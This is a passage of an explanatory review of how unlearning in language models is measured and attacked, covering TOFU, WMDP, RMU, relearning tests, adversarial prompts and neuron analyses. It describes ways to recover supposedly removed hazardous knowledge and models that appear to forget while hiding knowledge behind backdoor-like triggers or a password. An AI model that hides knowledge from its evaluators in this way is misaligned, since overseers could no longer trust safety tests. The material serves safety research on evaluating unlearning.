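Here *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, |*a*| is the number of tokens in the answer, and ã is the reworded truth. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so long answers are not penalized for their length. If the model gives the truth a probability of 0.6 per token and the false answers 0.15 on average, the ratio is 0.25, which means the model rates the truth as much more likely. If it gives both 0.3, the ratio is 1.

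The rewording matters because the model was fine-tuned on one exact sentence. A method might make that sentence unlikely without removing the fact from the model, and a test that used only the original wording would miss this.

### Forget quality

A model never trained on text about Montenegro may not have a ratio of 1. It may give historical fiction a higher probability than the five alternatives because the genre is common. Maini and colleagues therefore compared the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retain model, which they had fine-tuned without the forgotten authors. They preferred ratios to plain probabilities because two models trained with different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities, even if neither was trained on text about the author.

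The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each model, the test calculates the share of questions whose truth ratio falls below a given value. It then finds the value at which the two models' shares differ most and converts that difference into a p-value, which is the forget quality.

Maini and colleagues tried this test on two Llama 2 7B models, one that still knew all 200 authors and one that had never seen 20 of them. On the 400 questions about those 20, the p-value was about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the two models' truth ratios followed the same distribution, a difference this large would turn up by chance about twice in ten billion billion comparisons. When Llama 2 and the smaller Phi-1.5 were fine-tuned on the same authors and questioned about them, the p-value was 0.90, so a difference like theirs would turn up nine times in ten. A Llama 2 that had never trained on any invented author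 also passed when compared with the retain models on the forgotten authors, as it should.

A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and the test can detect smaller differences when there are more questions. Forgetting 20 authors involves 400 questions, and by the formula in the paper's appendix, the shares must differ by about 10 percentage points to bring the p-value below 0.05. Forgetting two authors involves only 40 questions, so the shares must differ by about 30 points. An unlearned model that differed from the retain model by 20 points would fail the larger task and pass the smaller one. Forget quality scores for the two tasks are therefore not comparable, although both run from 0 to 1.

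### Model utility

The other half of TOFU's score is model utility, which combines nine numbers from three measurements on each of three sets of questions. The questions cover the invented authors the model should remember, real authors, and general facts about the world. The measurements are the probability of the correct answer; ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer; and the truth ratio, reversed so that higher is better.

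The measurements can give conflicting results. A model may start to answer wrongly but still give the true answer the same probability as before, which Maini and colleagues call an "illusion of forgetting". Judged by ROUGE alone, the model would seem to have lost the knowledge.

Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a method that ruins the model's knowledge of real authors scores low even if it does well everywhere else. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

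### How Li and colleagues built WMDP

Li and colleagues had no retain model to compare with and no list of documents to delete, so they wrote an exam instead. The current version has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They chose multiple choice so that any researcher could score a model automatically. The scoring program takes as the answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, and does not use any text the model writes.

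The question writers began with threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where an AI system might help. In biology, the stages run from planning an attack through designing, building and testing an agent. In cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. Li and colleagues put nearly two-thirds of the cybersecurity questions on finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, because this stage is often the hardest. Only 20 questions are about gathering information.

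They could not simply ask about the most dangerous knowledge, since a public list of such questions would itself help attackers. They used three kinds of substitute:

- **Precursors.** Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous comes before the development of new ones, so a model that has lost the earlier knowledge should also have lost much of the later.
- **Neighbours.** Chemistry topics such as synthesis contain questions of very different sensitivity, and the writers took questions close to the boundary of what they considered safe to publish.
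- **Components.** A cyberweapon needs several parts, including a way to spread and a trigger, and the writers asked about parts that are mainly useful for attack.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and Li and colleagues removed any that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts then screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitivity, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against American export controls.

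Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They also argued that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps needed to build a weapon.

### RMU's scores

Li and colleagues applied RMU, their method of corrupting a model's internal activations on hazardous text, to three openly published models. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and conversation with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies. Guessing gives 25% on both WMDP and MMLU. The "lost" columns, calculated from their scores, show how much of the accuracy above 25% disappeared.

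| Model | Biology | Lost | Cybersecurity | Lost | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 84% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 83% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 89% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 84% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 82% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 79% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Zephyr's biology score fell by about half, but that figure understates the change because guessing alone earns some points. The model started 38.7 points above the score expected from guessing and lost 32.5 of them, or 84%. If it knew some of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would have known about 52% of the biology answers before RMU and 8% afterwards.

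The result is near random, as Li and colleagues describe it, but Zephyr's score of 31.2% is too high to be luck. A model that only guessed on the 1,273 questions would almost always score between about 22.5% and 27.5%.

On the same model, Zephyr, the older method by Yao and colleagues lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, while the conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00. RMU left Zephyr's chemistry score, which nobody had tried to lower, at 45.8%, so the damage did not spread to every dangerous-sounding subject.

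Unlearning also damaged legitimate knowledge. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would achieve, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. College biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, and college computer science from 50.0% to 49.0%. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so the near-total loss of one barely changes the overall score.

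TOFU's harmonic mean would have made this loss much more visible. When each score is converted, as above, into the share of answers the model knows, the ordinary average for the four subjects closest to the forgotten material falls from 0.45 to 0.28. The harmonic mean falls from 0.43 to 0.04, because the model retains almost no knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues reported the subject scores and wrote that RMU "unlearns too much", but other researchers tend to compare overall MMLU accuracy.

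### Why chance took the place of the retrained model

A retraining baseline is a model trained without the data to be deleted, so it is defined only when there is a list of that data. It remains well defined even if the model is too expensive to train. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* explains that a model learns a capability as a pattern across many documents, so there is no such list for a capability.

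If a developer picked a list of documents to exclude and retrained, the new model's score would depend on how long the list was. A model trained without a hundred virology papers might score almost as well on WMDP as the original, while one trained without any biology might do little better than guessing. Neither is obviously the right reference. In their 2026 survey of language-model unlearning, Xu and colleagues make the general point that a request that does not identify training data needs an explicit target and an explicit reference for evaluation. In WMDP, the target is the set of questions and the reference is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

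Random guessing is a convenient reference because nobody has to train a model to know its score. The score is also the same for every model and laboratory, so results are easy to compare.

A model trained on no hazardous text would probably score above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A student who has taken a good general biology course can often rule out one or two options in an expert question, and a language model can do the same. Pushing a model's score down to 25% may therefore require destroying some of the ordinary knowledge that makes elimination possible. Measuring how far above 25% a harmless model would score would require training one. TOFU does have a comparable baseline, because its retain model is trained without the data to be forgotten, and its score includes whatever can be guessed from other knowledge.

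### When a low score is a failure

The two standards conflict most sharply over how badly a model should do. MUSE, the six-part test for owners and deployers, has a measure of privacy leakage that Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, also use:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

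The AUC measures how well a membership inference attack works. It is the probability that an attacker, given one deleted passage and one that the model never trained on, ranks the deleted one as more likely to be training data. An attacker who cannot tell them apart has an AUC of 0.5.

In the example of the novelist Marta Lind, who wants a developer's model to forget an interview with her, suppose an attack on a model retrained without such interviews has an AUC of 0.5. If the unlearning is too weak, the AUC might be 0.75, which makes PrivLeak +0.5. If it is too strong, the deleted interviews become less probable than ordinary text the model has not seen, and the AUC might fall to 0.05, which makes PrivLeak −0.9. An attacker could then reverse the guess and be right 95% of the time. A negative PrivLeak therefore also counts as a breach of privacy, and the best score is zero.

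Nonsense fails on TOFU for a similar reason. A model that was never trained on an author still writes plausible answers, and some of its words match the true answers by chance. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports that when earlier methods had to forget 10 or 20 authors, their answers overlapped with the true ones far less than the retrained model's answers did. The paper interprets this as a sign that the earlier methods' answers were mostly nonsensical.

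A developer who removes hazardous knowledge does not need to hide the deletion and may even announce it. If the model replies to a question about enhancing a virus with gibberish, as Yi-34B did after RMU when Li and colleagues tried to jailbreak it, the attacker learns that something was removed but still has no answer. The one limit is that scores on four-option questions should fall to 25%, the level expected from guessing, rather than to zero, because a model that scored 5% would have to recognise the right answers in order to avoid them.

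A constructed case shows how a single model can pass one test and fail the other. A virologist, Ines Moreau, asks a company to delete her 20 papers from its model, and the company's safety team wants the model to lose expert virology. The company makes two new versions:

1. **Version A** is a model retrained from scratch without Moreau's papers. Other laboratories have published the same techniques, so its WMDP biology score is 63%, compared with 64% for the original.
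2. **Version B** is the original model after RMU on several thousand virology papers, Moreau's among them. Its WMDP biology score is 26%.

Version A is the retraining baseline, so it meets the privacy standard by definition, but it fails the safety test almost completely. Version B passes the safety test. To check it for privacy, the company writes 400 questions about the contents of Moreau's papers and computes truth ratios as in TOFU. Version A gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones on 70% of the questions, and version B does so on 50%. Version A does better because it learned the same facts from other sources. The 20-point difference gives a p-value of at most about two in ten million, so version B is not the model the company would have had without Moreau's papers. The company could improve version B's privacy score by restoring some virology, which is what the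 safety team wanted to remove.

### Averages and individuals

A privacy right belongs to each person, but most tests average over a randomly chosen forget set, which can hide leaks of rare data. In a collection of more than 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the code 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, appears once, so a random forget set will almost never include 484. Wei and colleagues took ordinary emails, changed only the area code to the rarest one, trained models on the altered emails and then unlearned those emails. Across six unlearning methods and three kinds of attack, the altered emails leaked at least 20% more in most cases. Wei and colleagues propose testing randomly chosen data, altered data and naturally rare data, and reporting the worst of the three results.

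WMDP's averages have a similar problem, though no person's rights are at stake. On the estimate above, Zephyr retained the equivalent of about 105 biology answers after RMU, but the total does not show which ones. Answers about the history of bioweapons programmes would matter little, but a few about the step where inexperienced attackers usually fail could matter more than all the rest together.

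### What four options leave out

A model can sometimes guess the answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing the subject, because the correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or the only one that fits the grammar. Suppose such clues let a model with no knowledge of biology score 35% on the biology questions. Zephyr's 31.2% after RMU would then be below the score of an ignorant model, most likely because Zephyr no longer processed the text properly. The 84% calculated above would also be wrong, because it assumes that an ignorant model scores 25%. Researchers can check for such clues by showing a model the options without the question, and can drop the items it still answers correctly.

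Multiple-choice questions also don't test writing. An attacker would ask a chatbot for an explanation, and choosing the right letter only roughly indicates whether the model could give one. The Harry Potter experiment had already shown that results can depend heavily on the test format. The unlearned model seemed ignorant when it completed passages but did about as well as the original on short questions. Removing the options and grading written answers avoids clues in the options but requires a reliable grader, which for hazardous subjects may mean paying experts to read the answers.

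Other critics object that what stops people from making biological weapons is a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill, not a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen those constraints, and that some knowledge helps people get around them, for example by evading the checks on orders of synthetic DNA. They also said that their questions cover some practical know-how, such as troubleshooting experiments. That is a reasonable defence of measuring knowledge, but choosing the right explanation for a failed experiment from four options is easier than working it out in the lab.

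A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge if the model has been through unlearning. An ordinary model that scores 30% most likely never learned the subject, whereas a model that scores 30% after RMU does so because it was trained to respond badly to this kind of text. Li and colleagues went some way towards telling ignorance from blocked answers by training simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations. These did only slightly better than chance, but they used the same four-option questions, so they did not show whether the model could explain a technique in its own words.

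### Asking for more than one score

Xu and colleagues have since proposed stricter rules for success. Developers would state in advance how much residual knowledge is acceptable, how much general ability the model must keep, and how far its other behaviour may change. The model must meet all three limits under every type of access and at every later time that the developer's claim covers. If any test is missing, the claim is unsupported, however good the other results are. A refusal to answer does not by itself show that anything has been removed. Under these rules, a WMDP score near 25% and a stable MMLU score would support little more than a claim about multiple-choice answers on the day of the test.

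But the older practice has continued. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, for example, evaluates its method on hazardous knowledge using WMDP accuracy in biology and cybersecurity, along with MMLU accuracy in related subjects.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that the test of success should depend on the threat. For copyrighted text, they consider it enough that the model stops reproducing the text, since the harm lies in the output. For personal information, they also want the knowledge weakened inside the model. For hazardous knowledge, they require "true forgetting", which means the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and they found no method that achieves this. They also judge that tests built around TOFU, MUSE and WMDP are good at detecting whether a model has stopped expressing knowledge but cannot certify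 that the knowledge is gone.

Their ranking judges the removal of weapons-relevant knowledge by the standard that privacy researchers devised for personal records. Moreau's case suggests that this standard, though demanding, is the wrong one here, because Version A is equivalent to a model retrained without the forget set and can still explain the virology.

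## Does the removed knowledge stay removed?

Someone who attacks a model after a privacy deletion usually wants to know whether a certain person's records were in the training data, and few people would spend months on that yes-or-no question. Someone who wants a weapon has more reason to keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If the model has open weights, they can also train it further. So when researchers began trying to remove weapons-relevant knowledge from models, they also began to test whether unlearning held up against deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge.

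Much of this testing concerns relearning, the return of supposedly forgotten knowledge after a small amount of further training. Casper had listed resistance to fine-tuning among his demands in 2023, and a re-test of the Harry Potter model had shown that it relearned easily. Several groups, including Łucki and colleagues (2024), then found that unlearned models were vulnerable to attacks that should have failed if the knowledge had been gone.

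*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why so little training is enough to restore an ability. Most unlearning methods leave the parameters close to their earlier values, so the structure behind the ability survives. Further training only has to reconnect that structure to the model's output, which takes much less training than learning the subject from scratch. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks accidentally undid unlearning.

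### Two sets of unrelated facts

A relearning experiment can be hard to interpret. Suppose an unlearned model can answer virology questions after being trained on virology papers. The papers may have taught it the answers, or the training may have uncovered knowledge it still had. Counting training steps does not show which happened, because nobody knows how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would have needed.

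Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two explanations. They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the fact should have ended up with the same parameters, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

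$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ is the parameters after training, *U* is the unlearning method and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, even a perfect analysis of the parameters would not help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

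A model can meet the retraining baseline and still fail this definition, if it learned the date from a second source.

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They collected facts that the model knew and that revealed almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all of them, then simulated an attacker by training the model on four-fifths of the facts and testing it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened does not tell the model when another did, so this training cannot teach it the held-back facts. It can only undo a general tendency to withhold or garble answers, so correct answers about the held-back facts must come from what the parameters still contain.

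Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using the unlearning methods gradient difference, RMU and fine-tuning on wrong answers. Three of their four datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years in which twentieth-century events happened, questions from the academic exam MMLU, and a filtered version of WMDP. For each of these, the attacker had 628 questions and the test used 157. Deeb and Roger did the unlearning on ordinary prose and the testing on multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by impairing the model's answers in only one format. They considered only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on the material to keep by no more than 5%.

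Their measure was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-back accuracy of the unlearned model after further training}}{\text{held-back accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

The recovery rate for pretrained knowledge was at least 88% for every method. RMU and gradient difference had lowered the scores convincingly before the recovery attempt, so they would have passed an ordinary test.

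The recovery rate doesn't subtract the points expected from guessing, so it makes unlearning look a little less effective than it is. If the original model scores 64% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 56%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores shows that about four-fifths of the original knowledge remains. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 39%. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result from several training settings and put the uncertainty at up to 5.5 percentage points, but all these factors together are far too small to explain the result.

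Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to protect the model's other abilities. They applied RMU more and more strongly to the dataset of years, until the model was so damaged that its accuracy on the material to keep had dropped to 25%. Further training still brought back most of the years, so the facts had not been removed.

The fourth dataset gave invented people random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same further training, so the first two methods may have come close to removing them. Deeb and Roger suspected that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they had only one such dataset.

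TOFU adds its invented authors to the model through fine-tuning, which may make them easier to forget than knowledge from pretraining, where models learn weapons-relevant knowledge and most real personal data.

### What the test can miss

To check that their test reliably finds hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the knowledge was still present. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning only on the second half, so the unlearning could not change the layers that had learned the facts. Accuracy on the birthdays to forget fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was still 82%. Further training on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the other forgotten ones to 83%.

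The test could still miss knowledge that a method hides differently for each fact, because uncovering some facts would then not help uncover the others. A reader's comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a companion post to the paper, describes a worse case, in which a model reveals its hazardous knowledge only to someone who types a password. The knowledge is still in the parameters, but an attacker without the password recovers nothing, so the model passes the test. A high recovery rate therefore shows that a method failed, but a low rate doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, only that this attack didn't recover it.

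A more severe limit is that the test needs unrelated facts. Deeb and Roger could not use WMDP as published, since some of its questions test skills and several depend on the same piece of information. They say the test cannot cover coding, for example, because practice on some programming problems helps with all the others. Barez and colleagues had identified such abilities as the hardest to unlearn, so the most rigorous test of removal applies only to the easier part of the problem, separate facts.

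Deeb and Roger also conceded that safety does not strictly require removal, since knowledge that is hard enough to reach may do no harm. But they argued that nobody can try every jailbreak, so developers tend to overestimate how hard the knowledge is to reach. They asked researchers to state whether a new method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access, and to publish the resulting models so that others could attack them.

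### Methods that try to resist further training

By 2026, several groups were designing methods to survive relearning. In February, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared existing methods in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). They trained unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further, varying how far each step could move the parameters, and measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The results below are for six of the methods. TAR and RepNoise were built to resist further training, and Rosati had helped to develop RepNoise.

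| Method | Before further training | Gentlest setting | Four stronger settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% after 120 steps | 62–67% after 20–33 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 63–65% after 23–40 steps |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 steps | 57–62% after 50–223 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 61–63% after 40–66 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 62–65% after 30–40 steps |
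| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 61–64% after 66–126 steps |

Xiao and colleagues measured 64.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, without any unlearning, on a filtered set of WMDP's biology questions. Every method in the table came close to that score at one or more settings, usually within a hundred steps. TAR prevented recovery almost perfectly at the gentlest setting and failed at all the others. A developer who tested only that setting would have concluded that TAR worked, but an attacker could use any of them.

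Rosati and colleagues also analysed why some models are slow to train. Training reduces a model's loss step by step, and where the loss curves sharply, long steps overshoot, so training has to take short ones. Their method, SpecDef, rewrites some of a model's layers so that the loss curves much more sharply but the model gives the same answers as before. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds.

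Rosati and colleagues proved that SpecDef slows ordinary training, but that an attacker who understands the defence can restore the original speed by making the model larger. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. The second result covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including SpecDef. The researchers therefore distinguished between accidental misuse, which such a defence can make less likely, and a motivated attacker, whom it cannot stop.

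In May, Xiao and colleagues looked for changes that further training does not easily reverse. A model's activations vary from one text to another mostly along a few directions, which the researchers call dominant components. The many remaining directions, the minor components, each account for little of the variation. The team found that gradient ascent and other unlearning methods mainly change activations along the dominant components, and that further training often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Changes along the minor components lasted better.

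Their analysis gives an approximate formula for the share of a change that further training reverses:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction in question, *T* is the amount of further training and *c* is a constant. If an attacker trains long enough to reverse 90% of a change along one direction, the same training reverses only about 2% of a change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula comes from a simplified version of the model that is accurate only for small changes to the parameters, and it assumes that the attacker's data and the forgotten material vary most along similar directions.

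Xiao and colleagues used this idea to modify existing methods. Their Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) ignores the dominant directions when it computes the forget loss. They combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes the dominant directions from each parameter update. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with RMU and MLP Breaking as the base methods. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of a model's multilayer perceptrons away from their original direction.

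| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

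In the last row, the model ends with about a fifth of its original knowledge, measured above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 94% for MLP Breaking alone. It loses almost no general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered the final score by 18.6 percentage points, and adding MCU as well lowered it by a further 5.6. MCU on its own changed little. The gains with RMU were smaller in biology, where further training returned the score to 49.8% for RMU alone and 47.6% with CIR.

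The 31.6% score does not show that the problem is nearly solved, because it is not comparable with the scores of over 60% that Rosati and colleagues measured. The subjects, question sets and attackers all differ. Deeb and Roger's attacker trains only on facts unrelated to the test, for up to six passes over 628 questions in their own experiments. That restriction makes the result easy to interpret, but a real attacker may have many relevant papers to train on. Rosati and colleagues allowed up to 510 training steps and varied the strength of the training, which exposed TAR's weakness. MCU appeared three months after their comparison and has not yet been tested in the same way.

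In November, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, returned to the idea of slowing harmful training. Model immunization means preparing a model before release so that it is hard to fine-tune for a chosen harmful purpose but still easy to fine-tune for others. Earlier work tried to do this by making the loss landscape curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. Nguyen and colleagues argued that this is not enough, because the loss can still fall quickly if it is steep where the attacker starts. They therefore also flatten the harmful loss around the released model, so that each step of harmful training reduces it only slightly.

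Models treated this way reportedly resist relearning better, and largely keep their usefulness and their capacity for harmless fine-tuning. The assumed attacker can choose the training settings but has a limited budget, so the claim is about how hard relearning is, not whether the knowledge is gone. The supporting proofs assume a loss with a single lowest point, which language models do not have. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments, and the method still needs to be tested against the outside attacks that defeated earlier defences.

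### The invented authors again

Researchers then tested whether an opponent could recover forgotten facts on TOFU, the privacy benchmark. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 invented authors and used several methods to make it forget two of them. A second language model wrote prompts to draw out the forgotten facts, including role-play, false claims of authority and reworded questions, and revised those that failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each reply gave away, from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

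| Method | Forget quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

AltPO resembles NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers. The three methods with the best forget quality leaked only 12 to 15 percentage points less than the model before unlearning. With only 40 questions, even a forget quality of 0.999 is weak evidence of forgetting. The score also measures the probability a model assigns to given answers, while the attacks test what it writes.

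The leakage figures are probably too high, though. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Some true answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the model unlearned with SimNPO correctly states that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model that had never read about him might well have guessed the same. Revising the prompts after each failure also gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

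The table compares the methods with a model that knows everything. Testing a model that had never trained on the two authors would show how much guessing and judging errors contribute to the leakage. If guessing easy facts were the main explanation, the methods would tend to leak on the same questions, but the correlations between them were weak, from −0.02 to 0.29. This evidence against guessing is only suggestive, because a noisy judge would also weaken the correlations.

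Translating the questions into seven other languages drew out far less. Only 2.95% of the replies passed the threshold for a leak, and German had the highest rate at 10%. Gupta and colleagues warned against comparing this directly with the other figures, because they had asked the translated questions plainly, without pressuring the model, and had measured leaks by shared wording. They found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but shared wording may miss a correct answer written in another script.

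*Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a Microsoft Research blog post of 30 November 2026 by the same researchers, described a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. Someone who has asked a company to delete their data might reasonably care about that gap, but comparing the model with a retrained one does not directly measure it. In a privacy audit, Goel et al. (2026) similarly found that the knowledge left in a model after unlearning correlated with its vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct the data. They suggested using a measure of the remaining knowledge to decide when a model should decline to answer, which would suppress the information without removing it.

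### Inside 23 unlearned models

The attacks described so far mostly work from outside the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons, the units inside a layer's multilayer perceptron, in models that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and released. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, they concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

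Shone and Dunlap scored the models in two ways, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). On the standard letter-choice test, accuracy fell towards the level of guessing. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

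"Most" is a loose standard, since a model that ranked the right answer first on 55% of those questions would be among the 14 even though it had kept only about 40% of the original knowledge after allowing for guessing. The other nine models may still have the knowledge too, because a different measurement might detect it. According to Infobae, the study did not assess whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, and it covered public research models but none of Anthropic's commercial ones.

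Examining the neurons revealed two ways the methods had lowered the scores. The methods that did best on the standard test worked like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour when a certain kind of input appears. Infobae reports that some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed mostly inactive on other text, and that their activity disrupted the calculation of the answer. Li and colleagues had noticed something similar about CUT, which worked by making activations larger. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage also affected ordinary text.

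Resetting a small group of the altered neurons to their earlier state brought back lost answers in some models, while resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. In some cases, a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). For CUT and one other method, reversing a single overall shift in the activations raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. These are diagnoses more than attacks, because the researchers had the original model to compare with, and anyone who has that model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one.

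The backdoor finding also bears on Li and colleagues' goal of making a model lose a whole subject using a limited sample of documents. A method can appear to achieve this by teaching the model to recognise the subject and malfunction whenever it comes up. The model then also fails on questions outside the forget set, which the benchmark rewards, but it retains the facts. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap doubt a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge missing from the forget set, and that a method that truly erased such knowledge might score worse on today's tests. They suggest isolating dangerous material during the original training instead.

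## Did safety research return to training without the data?

Safety research largely did return to training without the data. Shone and Dunlap's suggestion to isolate dangerous material during the original training fits a line of work, begun in 2024, that changes how models are trained instead of repairing finished ones. The new methods resemble the earliest ones in privacy research. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data resembles the retraining baseline, a model trained without the forget set. Confining a subject to separate parameters resembles SISA, which splits the data among separately trained models. Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network resembles approximate retraining.

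Retraining models to remove personal data was too expensive, because deletion requests keep arriving after a model is finished. But a developer can decide before training that a model should not learn how to enhance viruses, and leave out the relevant text once.

### Filtering the training text

In 2024, Li and colleagues considered filtering inadequate because an attacker could put the missing information back by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much fine-tuning that would take. Casper had proposed the "bioterror-scoped" model in 2023.

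They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, they filtered the text as follows:

1. They had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set.
2. A program searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to raise suspicion and stayed in the collection.
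3. The strong filter dropped all the other documents.
4. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text, a small classifier read the suspicious documents and dropped only those it judged hazardous. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology.

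They also found that choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer to 46% of WMDP's biology questions, so their unfiltered model's score of roughly 50% is less impressive than it looks. They therefore switched to two harder versions of the test. One keeps 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. On these, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. In the other version, the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than guessing.

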